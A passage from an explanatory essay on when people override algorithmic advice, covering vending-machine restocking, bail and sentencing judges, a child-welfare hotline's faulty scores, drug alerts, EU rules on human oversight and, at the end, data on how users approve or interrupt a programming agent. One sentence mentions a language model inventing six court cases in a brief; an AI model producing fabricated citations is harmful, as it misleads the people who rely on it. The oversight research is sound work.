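These weights are invented for illustration. If the machine sells 20 cans every week, the estimate falls from 40 to 30 after two weeks and to 24 after eight. The worker's knowledge has the most influence when the algorithm has no data of its own, which is also when the spare-parts merchants beat their tool. If the worker overrides the final recommendation instead, the override can be just as wrong in the eighth week as in the first.

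It is less clear why the workers became more willing to follow the algorithm. They may have valued having a say. But an algorithm that starts from a worker's own predictions will tend to recommend what he would have done without it, so his decisions will match its advice more often even if he is no more willing to follow it. To separate the two explanations, a company could ask all its workers for predictions, use those of only half the workers, and see whether the other half also followed the advice more often.

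Workload can't fully explain why workers were originally reluctant to follow the algorithm. Making predictions took them additional time and didn't reduce the restocking that following the algorithm required, so if effort were all that mattered, asking for predictions should not have helped.

The high performers' reluctance may have been reasonable. In his doctoral thesis, *Essays in industrial economics* (Kawaguchi, 2015), which also analysed a vending machine network in Tokyo, Kawaguchi estimated that the people who chose the products increased expected revenue by 19.6% over a baseline. Workers this skilled have less to gain from an algorithm, but their predictions can improve it more. That is a reason to ask for their predictions even if doing so doesn't make them more likely to follow its advice.

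Kawaguchi also found differences between workers that the experiment hadn't created, so they are weaker evidence about causes. Workers followed the algorithm more when sales were volatile or when they had higher "regret", which in research on learning algorithms means the loss from not having made the best choices. In both cases, including their predictions made less difference. The 2023 summary reverses the result on volatility, but Kawaguchi's own abstract is more reliable.

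When workers did adopt the advice, they avoided the busiest machines and concentrated on those with volatile sales. This is a sensible way to limit the cost of a failed trial, but it also gives the algorithm the least data on the machines where a better selection could earn the most.

These results are much less dramatic than those in the laboratory, where even a little control made people much more likely to choose the model. The students and online workers in those experiments had no routine to give up, and choosing the model saved them effort, whereas following the algorithm meant more work for the people who filled the vending machines.

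### Changing the advice or requiring its use

If many employees depart from an instruction in the same way, the instruction may be at fault. Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, applied this idea in a large field experiment in warehouses by redesigning an algorithm's packing instructions to anticipate when workers would deviate from them.

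An algorithm might always choose the smallest box that will hold an order, counting the cost of cardboard but not the packer's time. If the items fit that box only in one awkward arrangement, the packer may do better to use a larger one. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention an earlier version of the packing research among several studies in which people deviated because an algorithm missed some of the relevant costs or incentives. The researchers in those studies improved the algorithms once they understood why people deviated. At Zara the recommendations could stay the same, because the problem was how managers judged them.

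Changing an algorithm to match what people do is risky if they act from habit. If Zara had adjusted its recommendations to fit the managers' old rule, the managers would have followed the advice more often, but the company would probably have earned less. A company therefore needs to measure costs or profits as well as compliance. If the planner regularly cuts Monday's orders for one shop, her employer should compare her figures with the shop's sales and add her correction to the model only if it has improved the forecasts.

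Companies can also require people to use an algorithm for a while, hoping they will keep using it once they have a choice. Cao, Hu and colleagues studied this in *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, at a business where employees made bookings for students with an algorithm or by hand. During the experiment, some employees could use only the algorithm and others had to work manually. The researchers recorded whether each booking led to a purchase within 17 days and which method employees used after the experiment ended.

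As the title indicates, the researchers see forced use as a way to increase adoption. In the 2018 forecasting experiment, by contrast, people who had to accept a model's forecasts liked the model less afterwards than people who could adjust them. The results may differ because the studies compared forced use with different alternatives. An employee who has never tried an algorithm can learn that it works by being required to use it, but she might learn the same thing with less resentment if she could also correct it.

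A company can also use a temporary requirement to learn which overrides are worth keeping. The bakery could ask the planner to write down the order she would send to each shop, then use the model's forecast instead at a random half of the shops. It could compare waste and empty shelves under the two methods on the days when she and the model disagreed.

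## What happens when judges, caseworkers and clinicians override advice?

The bakery could let the model order for a random half of its shops because a few unsold rolls do little harm, but a court can't jail people at random to test whether its judges predict better than its algorithm. It also can't rely on looking up how past overrides turned out, because many have no outcome to check.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

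Many American courts use an algorithm to score how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. The judge sees the score, often with a recommendation to release or detain, and may override it.

Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 100 people and the judge detains 12 of them. The court's records would look the same whether all 12 would have offended if released, making every override right, or none would have, meaning she jailed 12 people for nothing.

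Researchers call it the selective-labels problem when a decision determines which outcomes (or "labels") end up in the data. If a judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice, the court finds out what happens, but it can't observe what a detained person would have done if released. So anyone who scores only the overrides with visible outcomes will find the lenient mistakes and miss the harsh ones. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*, lenders likewise learn that they were wrong only about the loans they grant.

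Judges in Virginia told researchers that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended, which gives them a reason to be harsh.

The results of about half of all overrides can be impossible to observe, because when a judge jails someone the algorithm recommended releasing, no one learns how that person would have behaved if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release, but recommendations to release were about five times as common, so the two kinds of override were about equally frequent. Depending on what one assumes about how the jailed defendants would have behaved, between 0% and 98% of the judges did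 worse than the algorithm.

### Bail judges

Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the court's roughly random assignment of judges to cases within each shift. If a judge released everyone, her defendants would still resemble those of her colleagues, so the misconduct rate among her defendants (the share who miss a court date or are arrested again) would show what would happen if nobody were jailed.

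Few real judges are that lenient. The researchers therefore plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of defendants the judge released, drew a line through the points and extended it to 100%. They did this for all defendants, then for only those below each of several risk scores. This gave them an estimate of the misconduct rate that the algorithm would have produced at any given release rate. They could then calculate, for each judge,

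effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

The release rate has to be the same because a judge who detains more people may see less misconduct without predicting it any better. The effect is zero if she agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier but wants to release fewer people, and positive if she detains the wrong people.

On average, overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. The second figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points compared with 6 for the first.

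The researchers also estimate that if the judges had released everyone, 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct, compared with 15.9% of those the judges did release. The total number of cases would still have been higher, because more people would have been released. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those 83 committed misconduct. Releasing all 100 would have led to nearly 15 cases.

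The same figures imply that only about 9% of the people in jail would have committed misconduct if released, so the judges seem to have detained people who were safer than those they released. This estimate is uncertain because the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point. The true share among the 17 of every 100 people who were jailed could be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it no less often than the other judges and had similar experience and politics. Only a past career in law enforcement clearly predicted performance, and judges with that background were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. With so many characteristics tested, one could easily appear to matter by chance.

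The better judges seem to have made better use of private information, the kind that also justifies overrides in business. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. Besides the facts used to calculate the score, the report could include a note that the defendant was homeless or a court officer's warning about a threat to a witness.

To find out whether judges used such information well, the researchers trained a second algorithm to imitate their decisions using only the facts that the risk algorithm had. The better judges outperformed their imitations, so the other information they considered was helping them. The other judges did worse than their imitations, giving too much weight to an out-of-state address, for example, and too little to the officer's warnings.

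The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable effect on misconduct rates.

In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race when they set money bail, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which of these factors matter. It's unclear how much this would help, because the survey relies on judges' own accounts of what they consider, which may be wrong.

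The comparison between the two groups is also less sharp than it sounds, because the researchers counted a judge as "high-skill" if the probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. The group can therefore include judges who probably did worse. Skill does seem to last, though, since judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise). A court could in principle use such records to decide whose overrides need a second opinion, but most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for that.

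### Other goals and the fear of blame

Bail judges in that city may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, so misconduct is a sensible measure of their overrides. Sentencing judges have other aims as well. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, which began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison.

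The scores influenced judges. A defendant just below the cutoff for a lenient recommendation was 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than one just above it, and received a sentence about 23% shorter. Since the two had almost the same score, the recommendation must have made the difference. But judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to spare someone jail or prison. Overall, they locked up the same share of nonviolent offenders as before, and there was no robust evidence that these offenders reoffended less.

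Many of the overrides benefited young people. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants had high scores, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less to blame. The scores made defendants under 23 about 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

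A judge who overrides the algorithm to be lenient with a 20-year-old may know that the defendant is likely to reoffend, so it would be a mistake to count the override as a bad prediction. Someone who cares only about preventing crime could still object to it. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence to the algorithm's advice would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether the overrides were good therefore depends partly on how one weighs these two effects, which data on reoffending cannot settle.

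Recommendations may also influence judges by changing who gets blamed. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only justify longer sentences, yet their sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges politically, because they could point to it if the person reoffended.

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found a similar effect on bail by comparing cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases, separately from any effect of the prediction itself. This fits the idea that a recommendation makes a decision less risky for the judge.

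Public pressure can also increase compliance without improving decisions. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before their re-election votes, then soon returned to normal. Defendants' misconduct barely changed, so the overrides the judges gave up seem to have done little net harm or good.

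### Trials and experiments with risk scores

Researchers can also randomise whether a judge sees the score. Imai and colleagues did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score. In their preliminary data, providing the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions or defendants' later behaviour (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020).

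A trial like this measures the value of showing judges the score, because the two groups of cases are otherwise alike. It doesn't show whether judges should have followed the score more closely, because that depends on what the people in jail would have done if released.

*Triage Score* (2026) addresses this with a newer trial of the same assessment in Utah. It compares three systems: the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. The researchers have all the information the judges had. If two defendants look the same on paper and the judge released only one, the researchers can use that defendant's behaviour to estimate how the other would have behaved. This works as long as the judge's choice didn't depend on something the records leave out, such as how the defendant behaved in court.

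Laboratory experiments can avoid the problem by using only people whose outcomes are known. In two experiments, Green and Chen asked online participants to estimate, from 0% to 100%, how likely real defendants were to miss court or be arrested again. All of the defendants had been released, so the predictions were easy to score, but the experiments left out people whom judges had considered too dangerous to release.

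The larger experiment, which Green and Chen describe in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had 1,156 participants in the bail task and 732 in a similar task about loans. Each prediction earned a score of

1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the person offended or failed to repay, and 0 otherwise. The average scores were:

| | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
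| People without the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People shown its prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who predicted first, then saw its prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| People shown its prediction and, afterwards, the outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People did better with the algorithm than without it, but still worse than the algorithm alone. These differences look small because the scale is compressed. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.75, the same as people who judged defendants without the algorithm. About 32% of the defendants committed a violation, so answering 30% every time would score about 0.78, which matches the best group of participants.

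Telling people the outcome of each case made their predictions worse. After the first case, many moved their predictions towards 0% or 100%, apparently because each outcome was either yes or no. In the experiments with misleading chatbots, feedback helped people recognise bad advice because each question had a right answer they could check. But if a defendant with a 30% risk goes on to offend, that doesn't show the 30% estimate was wrong. Notifying judges whenever someone they released is arrested might therefore make them worse at judging risk.

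Green and Chen also found that people couldn't tell how accurate they or the algorithm had been. In most conditions, people didn't rely on the algorithm more when its predictions turned out better. The test was hard because a prediction of 30% counted as good only if the defendant stayed out of trouble, which participants couldn't know in advance. The result suggests that people can't spot the individual cases in which a risk score will fail, but they might still recognise a faulty score if they had better information.

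### Wrong scores on a child welfare hotline

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study overrides in real cases. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses government records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or become the subject of another report. For each call, the worker sees a score from 1 to 20, which is the highest for any child involved.

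If the predicted risk of removal is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, but a worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool was calculating some scores wrongly, mainly because database queries returned zeros for things that had happened. A family's history could therefore be missing from the calculation. The county later worked out what the scores should have been. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the two sets of scores with the workers' decisions. They excluded calls that the law required staff to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, leaving 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

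They first checked that workers were paying attention to the tool. Staff kept investigating about 45% of calls, probably because the county investigates as many as it has the resources to, but their choice of calls changed. Among calls whose correct score required the mandatory label, staff investigated 58% before the launch and 71% after it.

Workers were less likely to follow the tool when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all calls that displayed the mandatory label, but 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but still followed most of the mistaken labels. Some of those investigations may have been justified anyway, because the caller could have described something alarming that no score would include.

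Workers did much better when the displayed score was too low. When it was between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of calls whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate calls that should have had the mandatory label whatever score was on the screen, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

The investigations suggest that these overrides were right. Among the families they visited with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest. The selective-labels problem applies here too. Nobody visited the families whose calls the hotline screened out, so these figures leave out any children in danger whom workers missed among those calls.

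The hotline workers succeeded where the students in Zurich had failed because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records in the county's own system. The students saw only the nine facts that their model used. The fault in the hotline tool affected its calculation but not the county's records, so if the tool had counted a mother's four earlier reports as zero, the worker could still see all four.

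This may also explain why workers corrected low scores better than high ones. A long history of reports stands out when the score is 12. But when the score is 19 and the records look unremarkable, a worker may assume the tool has found something she missed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues mention another likely reason: these workers had learned to judge calls before the tool existed. New hotline workers may never get as much practice reading the raw records. If that practice made the good overrides possible, the county could gradually lose this protection as experienced staff leave, even if the tool and the rules stay the same.

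The tool displayed a score with no explanation. If it had listed its inputs, a worker might have seen "earlier reports: 0" next to a family she knew well and reported the fault. Or she might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider both possible. In the experiment with New York apartments, people who could see a model's weights corrected fewer of its worst errors, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

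It's also possible that few workers noticed the scores were wrong. A worker who reads the file, decides that a child is in danger and sends someone to check will "correct" a low score even if she barely glanced at it. Her decision would still have protected the child. But it means a county can't rely on overrides to reveal a fault unless somebody examines them for patterns.

The study wasn't an experiment, and the calls with wrong scores differed from the rest because families without any history had little data that could go missing. Still, it would be unethical to run an experiment that showed hotline workers false scores about real children, so this study is unusually good evidence of what trained people do when an algorithm fails.

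### Drug alerts and medical scans

In hospitals, the most common algorithmic advice is probably the alert that appears when a doctor prescribes a drug. It may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or a dose that is too high for the patient's kidneys. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

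A high override rate could mean that doctors are careless or that the alerts are useless. Suppose doctors at each of two hospitals override 90 of every 100 alerts. At the first hospital, only 5 alerts concern a real danger, and the doctors heed all 5. At the second, 40 do, so the doctors dismiss at least 30 warnings of real danger.

Somebody has to review the cases to tell appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones. Nanji and colleagues did so in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014). Prescribers overrode about 53% of alerts, and reviewers considered about 53% of those overrides appropriate. So out of every 100 alerts, prescribers overrode about 28 appropriately and 25 inappropriately. The share of appropriate overrides ranged from 92% for allergy alerts to 12% for alerts about kidney function.

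The average therefore obscures two different problems. The allergy alerts were mostly a nuisance, and the clinics could have removed many of them. Prescribers also ignored the kidney alerts, even though those were mostly right.

Clinicians may override important alerts partly because of alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention to alerts after seeing too many unimportant ones. A doctor who has dismissed thirty pointless allergy warnings in a morning may dismiss a kidney warning without reading it. This differs from algorithm aversion because she may not object to the advice, or even know what it was. Explaining the kidney warning better won't help if she doesn't read it, but removing the pointless allergy warnings might.

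Reviewers' opinions are an imperfect standard because doctors disagree with one another, but outcomes are hard to use instead. Most patients who take a risky combination of drugs come to no harm, and when an alert leads a doctor to prescribe something else, nobody learns whether the original drug would have caused harm.

Advice on diagnosis is different because the doctor has to weigh it against her own reading of the evidence. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists an AI system's predictions about medical images. According to Angelova and colleagues, the predictions improved the radiologists' average accuracy only when they also received contextual information about the patient. This is consistent with the hotline, where staff also had information that the algorithm didn't use.

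Research on medical guidelines, which are rules rather than algorithmic predictions, offers mixed evidence on whether departing from them is a mistake. A 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues, cited by Angelova and colleagues, examined guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It found that measurable differences in how much patients would benefit didn't justify most departures, and that many doctors' choices were no better than random. But Finkelstein and colleagues found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines.

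If departures from guidelines were usually mistakes, the best-informed patients would probably make fewer of them. Doctors may know when a guideline doesn't fit their own case, or they may be overconfident about their own health. If they are overconfident, the second finding doesn't support overrides.

### Overrides and group disparities

People who override an algorithm's advice may treat two groups differently even if the algorithm treats them alike. Suppose it recommends releasing 100 Black and 100 white defendants with identical scores, and judges detain 20 of the Black defendants and 10 of the white ones. The whole disparity comes from the overrides, so an audit of the algorithm would miss it.

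Albright found that lenient recommendations to Kentucky judges widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with the same risk score. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of her work, give two reasons. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges were more likely to override a low or moderate score if the defendant was Black. The difference between counties could widen the gap even if each judge treated Black and white defendants the same.

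In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities across the state, though their data can't rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, because Black defendants had higher scores on average and judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores. Making judges follow every recommendation would remove this difference in leniency but increase the effect of the difference in scores. In simulations, full compliance might have increased racial disparities slightly.

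Laboratory participants behaved similarly. In the smaller experiment, reported in *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), 554 people judged defendants with or without a risk score. A score higher than people's own estimates raised their predictions 26% more for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36% more likely to predict a risk above the score when the defendant was Black.

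Asking people to predict before they see the score may reduce this problem. In the larger experiment, high scores influenced predictions about Black defendants much more than predictions about white ones (0.50 compared with 0.12, on a scale like the weight of advice). When people predicted first, the difference shrank from 0.38 to 0.07. The comparison is not entirely fair, because here the researchers measured influence from each person's own first prediction, which may already have been biased. But the racial gap in how far final predictions departed from the score, a measure without this flaw, also shrank, from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6.

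Overrides can also narrow disparities. About a third of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants equally likely to commit misconduct. These judges also tended to predict misconduct better, so they didn't have to choose between accuracy and fairness. In Allegheny County, the tool slightly reduced the share of calls about Black children that led to an investigation, and slightly raised it for white children. The share of the highest-risk calls that staff investigated didn't depend on how poor the neighbourhood was.

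Officials may also accept advice that matches a stereotype and doubt advice that doesn't. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports an experiment in the Netherlands in which 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that fitted stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert.

The pattern didn't appear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. Professional training may protect officials from this bias. But the researchers ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, so the civil servants may have been unusually alert to discrimination.

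## Does the power to override give people real control?

Bail judges and hotline workers could all overrule their algorithms. Most of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, while the hotline workers caught many of their tool's errors. So although the power to override may be enough to make a person feel in control, effective control also requires that she can tell when to intervene and that the decision changes when she does.

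### The illusion of control

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer described the "illusion of control", people's tendency to overestimate their influence over events. In one of her experiments, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets, either picking their own or taking the one the seller handed them. When an experimenter later asked what they would sell their ticket for, people who had picked their own wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

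Langer argued that people treat a game of chance as a game of skill when it has features that usually go with skill, such as choice and competition. But in 17 experiments with over 10,000 participants, Klusowski, Small and Simonsohn (2021) found that choice rarely made people think they were more likely to win, unless it really did improve their chances. People who picked their own ticket may ask more for it because they would regret selling a winner, even if they don't think picking it made it more likely to win.

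In other experiments, which measured perceived control more directly, people pressed buttons to try to turn on a light marked "Score", then estimated how much control they had over it. Their estimates rose with how often the light came on and were unrelated to how much control the buttons gave them. A planner could make the same mistake. In a month of steady sales, nearly all her orders will turn out well, and she may credit her adjustments even if the model alone would have done just as well.

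### Settings that do nothing

Software can also give people controls that don't work. In Vaccaro and colleagues' *The Illusion of Control* (2018), people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it came with controls, whether or not the controls worked. A slider that was supposed to filter posts by popularity, but actually put them in random order, raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. Users often held themselves responsible when the feed didn't change as they had expected.

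A later experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for a minute with a working slider, a fake slider, a button that swapped the first two threads, or no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was 0.13 points on the same scale. That difference was between people with the working slider and people with a randomly ordered feed and no slider, so the fake slider had an even smaller effect.

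Only 28% of the people with the fake slider used it. Hsu and colleagues estimated that using it raised the probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12% and slightly increased satisfaction. Low use doesn't fully explain the small average effect, because they found an equally small effect in follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users, who used the fake slider 60% of the time.

The working slider hardly raised satisfaction either, so these results don't mean that people see through fake controls. Participants may not have cared how a feed was sorted for one minute. A planner cares more about her orders, and she can check them. If her software discarded her corrections, a shop would receive 80 trays after she had entered 60, and someone would complain. Fake controls are more likely to go unnoticed when the result is hard to check, as in the hiring experiment by Zysk and colleagues, in which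 participants set priorities that didn't affect the recommendations.

Real controls can also be too weak to matter. In the 2018 forecasting experiments, people seemed to care little about how much they could change a model's output, so their willingness to use a system is a poor measure of how much control it gives them.

### What an effective override needs

For an override to correct an error, a person needs:

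- authority to change the decision, and software that carries out the change
- time to look at the case
- information that the algorithm lacks or has processed wrongly
- the skill to judge what that information means
- no penalty for disagreeing with the algorithm

Lacking any one of these can make the others useless. One way to see this is to break an override into steps:

chance of stopping an error = chance of checking × chance of recognising the error × chance of acting × chance that the action takes effect

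Suppose the planner checks half of the forecasts, recognises 60% of the errors among them and corrects 80% of those, and the software passes on every correction. She then stops 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 1 = 24% of the errors. More authority wouldn't help her, because all her corrections already take effect. If she had time to check every forecast just as carefully, she would stop 48%. The formula doesn't count the good forecasts she makes worse by overriding them.

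Skilled people often fail to check an AI system's output. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews why people rely too much on AI. The reasons include a lack of time and resources, interfaces that make accepting an answer effortless, and organisations that treat the system as an authority. The paper mentions lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers had the authority to remove the citations and the skill to look them up, but they didn't check.

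Penalties affect whether someone acts on an error she has recognised. If 20 trays go to waste, the planner can blame the software if she followed the model, but the mistake is hers if she overrode it. Suppose she minds being blamed for a bad override four times as much as being blamed for following bad advice. Weighing blame instead of money, she will override only when she thinks the forecast is more than 4/(1 + 4) = 80% likely to be wrong. She will therefore send a forecast that she thinks is 70% likely to be wrong, although the bakery would want her to change it.

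Courts may create a similar penalty for doctors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When an AI system recommended the standard treatment, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable if he accepted the advice than if he rejected it. When the system recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect him. A doctor with good reasons to depart from both the standard treatment and the AI's advice therefore takes a legal risk by acting on those reasons.

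An employer could remove the penalty without excusing careless overrides. It could judge whether the order was reasonable given what the planner knew on Friday, whether she followed the forecast or changed it.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and policing. A bakery's sales forecast wouldn't normally count, but a test that ranks its job applicants would. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what the people who oversee such a system must be able to do:

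- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop, for example with a stop button

The system's provider has to make this possible, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time and protection from blame, but neither appears in the provision.

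For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The amendment left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

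Awareness of automation bias will be hard to enforce. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and does too little about design and working conditions, which also cause the bias. An inspector can check that a manual contains a warning, but not that an employee still has it in mind at the end of a shift. Even then, the warning may not help much. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, despite a similar warning, most participants followed a chatbot that had always been wrong.

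Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as when a bank refuses a loan. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

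Under 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities, a company cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must be meaningfully involved. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that computing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A lender's formal power to ignore the score is therefore not a complete defence.

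Article 22 of the GDPR may change. The amendment to the AI Act came from a larger package whose proposed GDPR changes were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Neither article requires anyone to show that human overseers catch errors. Ben Green, who ran the experiments on risk scores with Chen, considers this a basic flaw. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that the evidence suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies expect.

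He goes on to argue that an agency should have to fix or stop using an algorithm that it knows makes serious errors. A rule requiring human review of each decision lets the agency keep the algorithm and describe it as safe, which creates a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the employee who approved the decision, even if she had little control and little chance of noticing the error.

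Some practitioners have a similar worry. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes one who warns that people see oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI once a human looks over its work.

The hotline in Allegheny County is the best counterexample to Green's first claim, and a few of the bail judges also did better than their algorithm, so it is too strong to say that people can't oversee algorithms. But the hotline workers had the family's records and years of practice without the tool. An agency can't assume that its own staff will do as well just because a policy requires it.

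Training might bring more people up to that standard, but the evidence for general training is weak. When He and colleagues gave people feedback on their own mistakes, it didn't clearly improve their use of advice. Teaching people about a specific way a system fails looks more promising, since a note about unusual apartments helped people correct a pricing model's worst errors. This kind of teaching can't prepare people for faults nobody has foreseen.

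Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could reject it. This would shift the burden of proof from the employee, who usually can't change the staffing or the software, to the agency, which can.

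A review before launch might still have missed the hotline's fault, where database queries returned zeros for things that had happened. An agency would have to keep checking the system after launch, and employees who know the cases would help. So Green's proposal works better as a condition for relying on human overrides than as a replacement for them.

### When an AI agent asks for permission

In the examples so far, the algorithm has given advice and a person has acted on it. An AI agent can act by itself, for example by running programs or sending messages. The planner might have one that orders flour, books vans and emails the shops, asking for her approval before each step. She could refuse any request, but she may get a hundred of them a day.

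The best data on how people handle requests for approval come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed its use in late 2025 and early 2026, when the agent asked before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from a user's message until the agent stops), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

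Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and start watching for problems. That is plausible, but the averages don't establish it. If experienced users never interrupted the 40% of sessions without approvals and interrupted 15% of turns in the rest, the overall rate would still be 0.6 × 15% = 9%, assuming similar numbers of turns per session. Showing that people still watch an agent after they stop approving its steps would require the interruption rate for only the sessions without approvals.

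Experience may not have caused the difference either. The data cover accounts opened after mid-September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user. These users may have been willing to skip approvals from the start. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more interruptions.

Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. Across all users, people supplied missing technical context or corrections in about 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, they took over the next step themselves, such as testing the program. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories, and because of privacy rules the researchers couldn't read the conversations to check the sorting.

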